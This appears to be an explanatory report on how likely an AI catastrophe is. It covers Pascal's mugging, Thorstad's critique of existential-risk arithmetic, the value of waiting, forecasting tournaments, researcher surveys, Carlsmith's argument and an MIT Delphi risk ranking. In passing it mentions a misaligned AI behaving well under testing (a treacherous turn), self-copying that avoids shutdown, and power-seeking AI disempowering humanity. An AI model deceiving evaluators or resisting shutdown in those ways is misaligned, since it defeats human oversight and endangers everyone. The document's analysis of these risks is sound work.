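Suppose someone thinks that a misaligned AGI has a 1% chance of killing everyone. That is a hundred trillion times the probability Pascal gives to the mugger keeping his promise. Nobody would call an airline passenger fanatical for refusing to board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing. The AGI risk also implies 80 million expected deaths among people now alive, so the argument for taking it seriously doesn't need 10¹⁶ future lives or a similarly large number.

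The thresholds that philosophers and mathematicians have proposed for ignoring a probability are far lower than 1%. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of longtermism, lists several in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025). The Marquis de Condorcet suggested about one in 100,000, Émile Borel one in a million, and Monton 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, or one in 2 quadrillion. Even the 0.0125% at which AGI tied with the pandemic in the earlier invented example is above all of these. People can still dispute an estimate of 1%, but that is a dispute about the facts, and the forecasting evidence bears on it.

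The objection is stronger against one person's efforts to reduce the risk. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If the effect is proportional to the money, a $1,000 donation has a one in 100 billion chance of doing so. Condorcet and Borel would ignore a chance that small, but Monton would not. A programme can therefore be sensible for a government to fund even if it looks like a case of Pascal's mugging to each person who contributes.

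Greaves and MacAskill defend acting on small probabilities by pointing out that it isn't fanatical to wear a helmet on a 35-mile bike ride, which carries about a one in a million risk of death. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum post, replies that people wear helmets and seat belts as part of reducing a larger overall risk of dying, so this behavior doesn't show that any sacrifice is justified by a single one in a million chance of a huge benefit. This is a good point about isolated bets, but it applies less well to a donor whose contribution is part of a large effort, since donating in that case is much more like wearing a helmet on one of many rides.

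It also seems odd to excuse every donor because each contribution is small. If a million donors each ignore their one in 100 billion chance, they jointly pass up a one in 100,000 chance that many of them would have thought worth paying for. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, she rejects this excuse, called the "No Difference Argument", even for people who do ignore small probabilities. In any case, the size of a donor's influence has no bearing on how severe the risk is.

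### How much future one century can save

Thorstad's series *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* criticizes Bostrom's calculation on different grounds. Preventing a catastrophe this century does not secure a billion years for humanity, because humanity still has to survive each later century.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and each carries the same risk *r* of existential catastrophe. Call the expected value of the whole future *V*. With probability 1 − *r* humanity survives this century, gains *v*, and then faces a future that is again worth *V*:

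*V* = (1 − *r*)(*v* + *V*)

Rearranging this gives *v* + *V* = *v*/*r*, which is what survival to the end of this century is worth. Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*. The chance of survival goes up by *f* × *r*, so the gain is

*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

Cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains the same amount whatever the risk *r* is, because *r* cancels out. If *r* is 20% per century, survival is worth 5*v*, where *v* is the value of a single century, and cutting the risk from 20% to 18% gains 0.02 × 5*v* = 0.1*v*. If *r* is 1%, survival is worth 100*v*, but cutting the risk by a tenth removes only 0.1 percentage points, so the gain is again 0.1*v*. Even removing this century's risk completely would gain only *v*.

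The effect on Bostrom's figure is drastic. His assumptions amount to a billion lives per century. At a constant risk of 20%, the upper end of the range of estimates for this century that he calls typical, a cut of one millionth of a percentage point is worth

10⁻⁸ × 10⁹/0.2 = 50 lives

instead of a hundred million. There's an irony here, because the more dangerous someone thinks every century is, the less a given reduction in this century's risk achieves. The result does not make AGI unimportant, however. Removing this century's risk completely would still be worth a whole century of human life, which is roughly what one gets by counting only the people alive today. The same limit applies to every existential risk, so it changes how they compare with ordinary harms but not how they compare with each other.

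The usual reply is that risk won't stay constant. Humanity may be passing through a "time of perils", with high risk now and very low risk once it has learned to manage dangerous technology or has spread to other planets. If the risk is *r*₁ this century and *r*₂ in every later one, survival is worth *v*/*r*₂ and the gain becomes

*f* × *r*₁ × *v*/*r*₂.

With *r*₁ at 20% and *r*₂ at 0.001%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains 2,000*v*, 20,000 times as much as before. The gain shrinks the longer the danger lasts, falling to about 29*v* if humanity has to get through twenty centuries at 20% risk before the safe period begins.

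Thorstad answers that this requires risk to be very high today, to fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then to stay low without exception for perhaps a million or a billion years. He thinks this combination is implausible to begin with and that nobody has offered enough evidence for it.

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell replies that the time of perils doesn't have to be likely. Even a 1% chance that it is real makes the expected gain in the example at least 20*v*. Thorstad calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit" and points out that anyone can invent high-stakes hypotheses, such as a "time of carols" in which everyone in the future is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give that a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Most detailed claims about the distant future exclude one another, so most of them must have very low probabilities,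 and 1% is not a modest default. If someone repeats the gambit, assigning 1% each to the time of perils, a claim about the size of future populations and a claim about the right decision theory, the chance that all three are true is one in a million, assuming they are independent.

In comments on the post, Yetter-Chappell objects that Thorstad treats his own starting assumptions as neutral. Yetter-Chappell finds it reasonable to think that humanity will become stable if it survives the next few centuries, and finds Thorstad's near-certainty about the limits of future technology implausible. Arithmetic can't settle this disagreement, but it does show how much confidence in the time of perils is needed. In the example, the time of perils contributes more than the constant-risk model once its probability exceeds about one in 20,000. A person could reasonably doubt it very strongly and still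 give it a higher probability than that. Thorstad is right, though, that doing so requires evidence rather than a number chosen because it sounds cautious.

### Counting only people alive now

Someone who finds all this too speculative can leave future generations out of the calculation. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley have argued that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which considers present citizens and what they would pay to make their lives safer.

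For example, on Greaves and MacAskill's figure, $1 billion buys a one in 100,000 chance of saving 8 billion people. That saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. A country of 300 million people that pays the full amount and counts only its own citizens saves 3,000 lives in expectation, at about $333,000 each, which is still well below the several million dollars per life that American regulators commonly use. This calculation assumes that the catastrophe would kill everyone and would happen while today's people are alive. It also assumes that money can reduce the risk by that much, which is probably the hardest part to establish. But it does not rely on a tiny probability of a vast reward, and Thorstad's result does not affect it.

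Even if preventing an AGI catastrophe is in the present generation's interest, the next dollar may do more good elsewhere. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, compared AGI safety, which they chose because they regarded AGI as the greatest existential risk, with preparing to feed people after a solar storm, nuclear explosion or cyberattack disables the electricity supply. They found that both save lives cheaply in the present generation. For the long-term future, one of their models, based partly on a poll at an Effective Altruism conference, gave 99% or more confidence that the first money spent on preparing for industrial collapse would do more good than money spent on AGI safety. That confidence fell to about 88% after $30 million had been spent on such preparation. A second model, which used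 one author's estimates, gave about 99% confidence for the first money and 50% after $30 million.

Those confidence levels deserve some scepticism, because the inputs are opinions and the lead author works for an organisation that promotes this sort of preparation. Denkenberger and colleagues also say that uncertainty about the models probably reduces the figures. Still, their reasoning is easy to follow. A smaller risk that hardly anyone has worked on can offer cheap improvements, such as a backup radio network, while a larger one may require a lot of spending before anything changes.

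### How low should the bar be?

Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks today. Price thinks people should care about both present and future risks, and that *Nature* had nothing like the expertise needed to dismiss the concerns of leading AI researchers.

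His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the night before that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the real risk at about one in 100. For a technology that might kill 8 billion people, Price looks to commercial aviation, a safer industry with roughly 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, or one per 10 million flights. He suggests that rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI.

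A risk of one in 10 million would amount to 800 expected deaths, fewer than the 900 from fraud in the invented table earlier in this report. A danger can therefore meet Price's threshold for attention and still rank far from the top. It is also unclear what would count as a single flight in the case of AI. A limit of one in 10 million for each new AI system would permit much more danger over a decade than the same limit for the technology as a whole.

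One could also argue that the acceptable probability of disaster should be far lower for AGI, since a plane crash kills perhaps 200 people and an AGI might kill 40 million times as many. Lowering it in proportion gives one in 400 trillion. No developer could ever demonstrate a risk that low, and the standard brings back the problem of Pascal's mugging, because a large enough threat would stop anyone from building anything. Price sees this danger and relies on experts to separate serious warnings from silly ones. He also says the objection doesn't apply to AI at present, because the probabilities that experts give are nowhere near that small.

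Even one in 10 million is probably beyond what anyone could show, for a reason Bostrom takes from work by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. Suppose a careful analysis puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the analysis contains a crucial flaw, and the catastrophe has a 1% probability in that case, the overall risk is about one in 100,000, nearly all of it from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. The same reasoning counts against people who dismiss catastrophic risk from AI with great confidence, and Price asks whether they have realistically estimated their own chance of error. The reasoning is less useful for supporting any particular figure, since the 1% and the one in 1,000 are themselves guesses.

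### The value of waiting

Taking a warning seriously may mean only that developers should wait until they know more. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed decisions such as whether to build on a piece of wild land. A developer who waits can still build next year, but can't restore the wilderness after building. Being free to decide later, with better information, has value in itself, which economists call option value. Comparing building now with never building leaves out this value.

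An example with invented numbers shows how large the value of waiting can be. Suppose a new AI system will probably bring a benefit of 100 but has a 5% chance of causing a loss of 1,000 instead. Waiting will reveal which outcome to expect but will reduce the benefit to 90.

| Choice | If safe (95%) | If harmful (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | −1,000 | 45 |
| Wait, then build only if safe | 90 | 0 | 85.5 |
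| Build now, with the loss held to 50 | 100 | −50 | 92.5 |

Building now has a positive expected value, so a developer who never considers waiting will go ahead. But waiting has almost twice the expected value. It reduces the payoff by 10 in the 95% of cases where the system is safe, or by 9.5 on average, and avoids an average loss of 50.

The last row shows why it matters whether people can correct a mistake. If they could stop the system early enough to limit the loss to 50, building now would be better, because there would be less to gain from waiting. With these numbers, waiting is better whenever the loss exceeds 190. Irreversibility affects the calculation because it makes the loss larger and because nobody can take the decision back.

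A real delay may not show whether the system is safe. If there is only some chance that it will, and the developer builds the system anyway if it doesn't, waiting is better than building now when that chance is above 19%. According to the argument for a treacherous turn, a misaligned AI could behave well in every test. Another year of testing might then tell the developer nothing new, and the time would be better spent on methods that don't rely on the AI's behaviour.

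Waiting also does little good if somebody else builds the same system in the meantime. Suppose a rival is certain to do so and any catastrophe would harm everyone. A developer who waits then gets 90 if the system is safe and still loses 1,000 if it isn't. The expected value of waiting is 35.5, compared with 45 for building now. Each developer can therefore prefer to go ahead, even though all would be better off if everyone waited.

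## How low is the probability? The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The examples so far used invented probabilities because nobody knows the real probability. One of the most thorough attempts to estimate it is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the tournament from June to October 2022 and published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023).

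Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about near-term events. The other 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. The organisers hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce estimates both groups could accept.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online groups of either superforecasters or experts (*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, 2023). In later rounds, superforecasters and experts worked in mixed teams and read what other teams had written. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions.

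It is hard to reward an accurate forecast of extinction because no one would survive to receive the reward. The institute paid for accuracy on questions that would be settled within a few years. For longer-term questions, it rewarded participants for correctly predicting what the others would say. This gave them a reason to think carefully, but partly about each other's opinions rather than about the danger.

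The median forecasts for AI were as follows.

| By 2100 | Experts on AI | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |

Both groups ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, ahead of nuclear war and engineered pathogens, even though the superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely. For a smaller catastrophe that kills 10% of people, the superforecasters ranked nuclear war first, with a probability of about 4%.

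News reports sometimes omit the disagreement. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate of extinction from AI as "near 3 per cent", but that is only the experts' estimate.

### Why the two groups did not converge

Four months of argument hardly narrowed the disagreement between the groups. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the results, reports that the plan to reach a consensus failed.

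The Forecasting Research Institute then gathered 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to find out why. The concerned group, all of them experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions that would have an answer by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

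The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would severely damage humanity within the next thousand years. This question was broader because it also covered large falls in population and very low well-being. Still, the sceptics' answers suggest that many of them do not consider AI harmless. They doubt that the worst will happen this century, perhaps because they expect change to be slow enough for people to adapt.

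### What the short-term questions showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's report on them, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to the scores that language models later achieved on three tests.

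| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The experts gave each result between two and three and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Multiplying those ratios would favour the experts by about 17 to 1, but this is valid only if the three tests are independent. A general improvement in language models raises all three scores, so the combined evidence is probably not much stronger than the evidence from one test.

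This evidence is also about the speed of AI progress, and someone can expect fast progress without expecting a disaster. In the institute's survey of April and May 2026, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts did. Their median date for an AI that succeeds at 80% of eight-hour software tasks was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

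In late spring 2026, the institute asked separately about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Bloomberg, in an article carried by the Greek site Insider.gr, calls the institute's polling the best attempt it knows of to answer such questions. The article concludes that AI will "probably not" kill everyone, but that the odds remain worryingly high.

### What AI researchers say

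The tournament had fewer than 200 participants. The research group AI Impacts surveyed far more people in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, all of them researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. In 2023 it asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

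Respondents disagreed widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The choice between median and mean therefore matters. If nine people say 1% and one says 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.9%. Expected harm is proportional to probability, so anyone who gives all ten answers equal weight should use the mean. The median is useful because a few careless answers can't move it far, and some people say 50% when they mean that they have no idea.

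The estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, AI Impacts put two other versions of it to different researchers. One added a limit of 100 years, and the mean answer was 14.4%. The other asked only about catastrophes that happen because people can't control advanced AI. These are a subset of the catastrophes in the general question, so they can't be more probable, yet the estimates were higher, with a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

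AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. On the general question, the median doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, adds that across all three wordings, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

Only about a tenth of the 19,874 people invited replied, and those who worry about AI may have been keener to do so. Across the three wordings of the question, 1,489 researchers gave a mean probability of 18.2%. Even if everyone else on the list thought the probability was exactly zero, which they surely did not, the mean for the whole list would still be about 1.4%. The low response rate can therefore explain part of the 18.2% figure, but correcting for it would not make the figure negligible.

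Other biases don't all point the same way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put a similar question to the audience at a Harvard event, and the mean answer was 50.5%, which shows how far a self-selected group can differ from researchers in general. In the other direction, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. They may be unaware of the danger, or worried people may be more likely to study safety. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences it draws on.

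*Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects much higher figures from some of those researchers. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The last two figures can't be compared directly, because Irving's has no time limit and Williams's depends on what governments and companies do.

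AI systems don't give an independent opinion either. Kauk put the general question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied far less than the researchers' did. In their explanations, 18% of the models' responses referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk concludes that the models are probably repeating what people have written.

Researchers who give a 10% chance of extinction don't necessarily put it at the top of their worries either. In the same AI Impacts survey, 83% thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, but only 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. These answers are compatible with the probabilities,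 since a person can worry most about what is nearly certain to happen, but they show that many of the people who supply the probabilities don't rank risks by expected harm.

When advanced AI will arrive is again a separate question from how dangerous it will be. AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median date for a 50% chance of this moved from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, while the median probability of extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5%. The date then moved only five more years, to 2042, while the probability doubled to 10%. The dates also depend on the wording of the question: when AI Impacts asked in 2024 about automating every occupation instead of every task, the median was 2098.

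### Carlsmith's six probabilities

A single number from a survey doesn't show where people disagree. Carlsmith tried to show this by giving his own probability for each of the six steps in his argument.

| Step | Carlsmith (2021) | Two steps raised | Two steps lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful, agent-like AI is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 80% | 80% |
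| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 40% | 80% | 10% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has lost its power | 40% | 80% | 10% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Product | 5.1% | 20.6% | 0.3% |

Only the first column of figures is his. The others differ from it in two of the six steps, and the product ranges from roughly the superforecasters' figure for extinction to that of the concerned group in the follow-up study. The outcomes and dates aren't identical, so the match is partly luck. But the columns show that two people who agree about the future of AI technology and the incentives to build it can still give estimates that differ by a factor of 64 because they disagree about alignment and recovery.

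Carlsmith was unsure about both of those steps. He expected full alignment to be very hard, but he also expected ordinary testing to catch many problems, and companies to face lawsuits and public anger if they released something dangerous. On the fifth step, he pointed out that a trillion dollars is about six times the damage of Hurricane Katrina, which is far less severe than disempowering all of humanity. People might contain the early failures and then change the rules, as some countries did with nuclear power after accidents. But he also thought the situation would look dire if things had got that far.

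He considered 5% imprecise. Using low or high values at every step gave him a range of about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to above 10%.

Multiplying a long chain of probabilities can make the answer too low. People are reluctant to call anything nearly certain, and someone who never gives a step more than 90% can't get more than 53% from six steps, or 12% from twenty, however strong the evidence is. Each estimate should assume that the earlier steps have happened, which is hard to imagine properly. In a world where misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, alignment has proved harder and governments less competent than most people now expect, which should raise the probability of the next step. A catastrophe might also happen by a route outside the chain. Carlsmith mentions AI that people build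 out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. For that reason he regards the product of his probabilities as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI.

Carlsmith answers that a short chain has a problem too, because it hides how many things have to go wrong. He tried a version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is weak reassurance, because by then he was used to the first answer. He also warns that most of the people he discusses the subject with were already worried about it, which might have pushed his figures up.

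### What "low" amounts to

The estimates cover different outcomes and periods, as the following table shows.

| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the follow-up study | existential catastrophe | by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Superforecasters | extinction | by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts on AI in the tournament | extinction | by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | extinction or disempowerment | no limit | 5% (median) |
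| AI researchers, 2024 survey | extinction or disempowerment | no limit | 10% (median) |
| Carlsmith | existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | by 2070 | 5%, later above 10% |
| Concerned group in the follow-up study | existential catastrophe | by 2100 | 20% |

All the estimates in the table are below 50%, so everyone in it expects that humanity will probably avoid the worst. But "low" here ranges from about one chance in 830 to one in five. The word fits the first two rows well, but it is a strange description of 10%, since many risk management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", according to IDM.

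The length of the period explains part of the difference. If a 20% risk were spread evenly over the years to 2100, the risk in any five-year period would be about 1.4%. For a 3% risk, it would be about 0.2%. The danger would not be spread evenly, however, because it depends on when AGI arrives. Saeri and colleagues' experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years above 10% for most of the AI risks they rated, but their threshold for a catastrophe was far lower.

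Even the sceptics' 0.12% is almost ten times the 0.0125% at which AGI tied with the pandemic in the invented example. If the catastrophe killed everyone now alive, 0.12% would mean 9.6 million expected deaths and 20% would mean 1.6 billion. Both groups would therefore rank AGI first in that example, although they would disagree about how much society should give up to reduce the risk. (The death tolls are upper limits, since people might survive an existential catastrophe.)

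### Do such probabilities mean anything?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not use figures like these. Forecasters usually rely on a record of similar cases or on a theory that has passed tests, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither exists for an AI catastrophe.

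Forecasters can't estimate this risk from past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, because no species has ever built machines more capable than itself. They have to rely on analogies, and their estimates depend largely on which one they choose. Carlsmith discusses a popular analogy, that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. But chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice and have never controlled the fate of mice, so greater intelligence alone doesn't guarantee control.

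There is also no theory to make up for the missing cases. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a large asteroid strike from orbits and craters, using well-tested physics. Nobody has comparable equations for how an AI's goals develop or how governments would respond if an AI escaped.

That leaves judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone has shown good judgement about events this rare. Superforecasters earn the title by predicting fairly ordinary events, which give quick feedback. Skill at telling 40% from 60% may not help with telling 3% from 0.38%, and there is almost no way to check. Suppose someone thinks the tournament's experts and superforecasters are equally likely to be right about extinction, and humanity is still alive in 2100, 78 years later. The experts put the chance of survival at 97% and the superforecasters at 99.62%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the experts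 were right falls only from 50% to 49.3%.

Some people who estimate the risk agree that their numbers are guesses. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, puts it at 10% to 20%, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes him as saying that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just giving you their gut feeling". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, goes further in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, saying that scientific claims have to be falsifiable so that people can prove or disprove them.

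Khlaaf's standard is fair for a scientific theory, but it would also rule out the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, and so would Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. If no estimate is reliable, nobody has shown that the probability is low. Parts of the scenario can also be tested before 2100. One example is the question about AI systems copying themselves, though the participants expected to learn little from it.

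The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments still have to decide what to do if they refuse to estimate the probability. Carlsmith writes that our actions often express "bets" about the future even when nobody makes a forecast. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safeguard would halve the chance of a catastrophe that kills 8 billion people, and that the same money could save 10,000 lives for certain. The safeguard saves more lives in expectation if the probability of the catastrophe is above one in 400,000. A government that rejects the safeguard because it expects the money to save more lives elsewhere is acting as if the probability is lower than that, even if no official has estimated it.

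This reply shows that a decision implies a view about the probability, but not that anyone's estimate is good. The claim that the safeguard would halve the risk is as much a guess as the estimate of the risk itself. Narayanan and Kapoor also have a political objection that the arithmetic doesn't address. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could reasonably accept, and an estimate is not such a reason when another group of careful forecasters puts the probability a hundred times lower.

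They prefer policies that make sense across the whole range of estimates. Better security at AI companies is a plausible example, since it also protects against ordinary theft and sabotage, and people with estimates of 0.12% and 20% could both support it. Agreement on the worldwide halt that MIRI wants is much harder to find. A halt would delay whatever medicines and other benefits advanced AI might bring, so whether it is worthwhile depends heavily on the probability, and a government has to either support it or not.

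## The 2026 Delphi ranking of 24 AI risks

Judging whether misalignment is a greater danger than other AI risks requires rating many risks on the same scale. Even a reliable probability for an AI catastrophe would not allow that comparison. Few surveys had attempted such a rating before Saeri and colleagues published theirs in June 2026. Their list of 24 risks comes from an earlier review that sorted most of 1,725 documented risks into categories. The list includes toxic content, loss of privacy and "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", or AI misalignment for short.

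MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Sharing reasons clears up disagreements that come only from misreading the question, and anonymity prevents anyone from winning an argument through seniority. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and answered between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. They included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, university researchers, government policymakers and risk managers from large companies.

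For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they judged each level to be by late 2030. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | minor injuries at most | under $10,000 | minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | election interference |
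| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | over $100 billion | global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to rate an event that would cause several kinds of harm at the highest level that applied. An event that cost $200 billion and killed nobody would therefore count as catastrophic.

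The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments continue their current practices and add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

### The top five, and where misalignment comes

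To rank the risks, the researchers turned each set of points into an average level. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic harm. Its mean severity is

0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55.

These five risks had the highest means under business as usual. The last column, calculated from the two before it, is the average level of harm if no catastrophe happens.

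| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Average level otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 3.08 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 3.19 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 3.09 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 3.13 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 3.21 |

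"Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. "Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design that can cause harm through misuse, misalignment or accident.

Misalignment ranks sixth or lower, so its mean can't be above 3.44. But its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe fell by 8 percentage points to 9% under pragmatic mitigations, so it was about 17% under business as usual. The experts therefore thought misalignment much more likely to cause a catastrophe than false information, which ranks above it, and about as likely as competitive dynamics.

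By default, the chart in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View* sorts the risks by their chance of catastrophe, but readers can sort them by mean severity instead. News coverage can blur the difference. Axios' headline *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) sounds like a ranking by probability, but the study ranked its top five by mean severity.

The means for first and fifth place are also only 0.05 apart, which is the effect of moving five of an expert's 100 points up by one level. The intervals for the chance of catastrophe overlap as well. Misalignment's absence from the top five is therefore weak evidence that experts consider it less severe than the risks ranked there.

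### How a likelier catastrophe can rank lower

Suppose a risk has a mean of *m* and a probability *p* of catastrophe. The catastrophe contributes 5*p* to the mean, so the remaining outcomes have an average level of

(*m* − 5*p*) / (1 − *p*).

If nothing catastrophic happens, the expected harm is (3.44 − 0.64)/0.872, or 3.21, for false information and at most (3.44 − 0.85)/0.83, or 3.12, for misalignment. The experts expected false information to do more harm in that case, which outweighed its lower chance of catastrophe. Similarly, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, both in the top five, have the same mean, although a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities is almost five percentage points more likely.

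The effect is much stronger for someone who thinks that misalignment will either cause a catastrophe or do almost no harm. If this person gives 17 points to catastrophe and 83 to negligible harm, the mean is

0.17 × 5 + 0.83 × 1 = 1.68.

A risk that is certain to kill 50 people has a mean severity of 3, because all 100 points go to "substantial". A risk with a 17% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a million people ranks far below it, despite an expected toll of at least 170,000 deaths. Ranking by mean severity therefore works against risks that are fairly unlikely but would cause extreme loss, and the argument for putting AGI first relies on AGI being such a risk.

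Some experts' comments show how their beliefs about AI affected the points they gave. One wrote that a single superintelligent AI might be either aligned or catastrophically misaligned, with almost nothing in between. But this expert expected a growing number of narrower systems by 2030, each pursuing goals such as profit or user engagement, and so spread the points more evenly. Others doubted that AI has goals of its own. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about how many points to give to catastrophe, particularly for risks such as misalignment that have no historical record.

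The underlying problem is that the five levels form an ordinal scale. Its numbers rank outcomes but don't measure the distance between them. Anyone who averages them assumes that the step from "severe" to "catastrophic" is the same size as the step from "negligible" to "minor".

Averaging the levels gives rare, enormous losses far too little weight for a ranking by expected harm. Up to level 4, each level's upper limit in dollars is a hundred times that of the level below. If an event is equally likely to cost $1 million, the top of level 2, or $10 billion, the top of level 4, its average level is 3, which covers losses of up to $100 million. Its expected loss is about $5 billion, fifty times that limit. The gap arises because averaging the levels is close to averaging the number of zeros in the losses.

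### The ceiling

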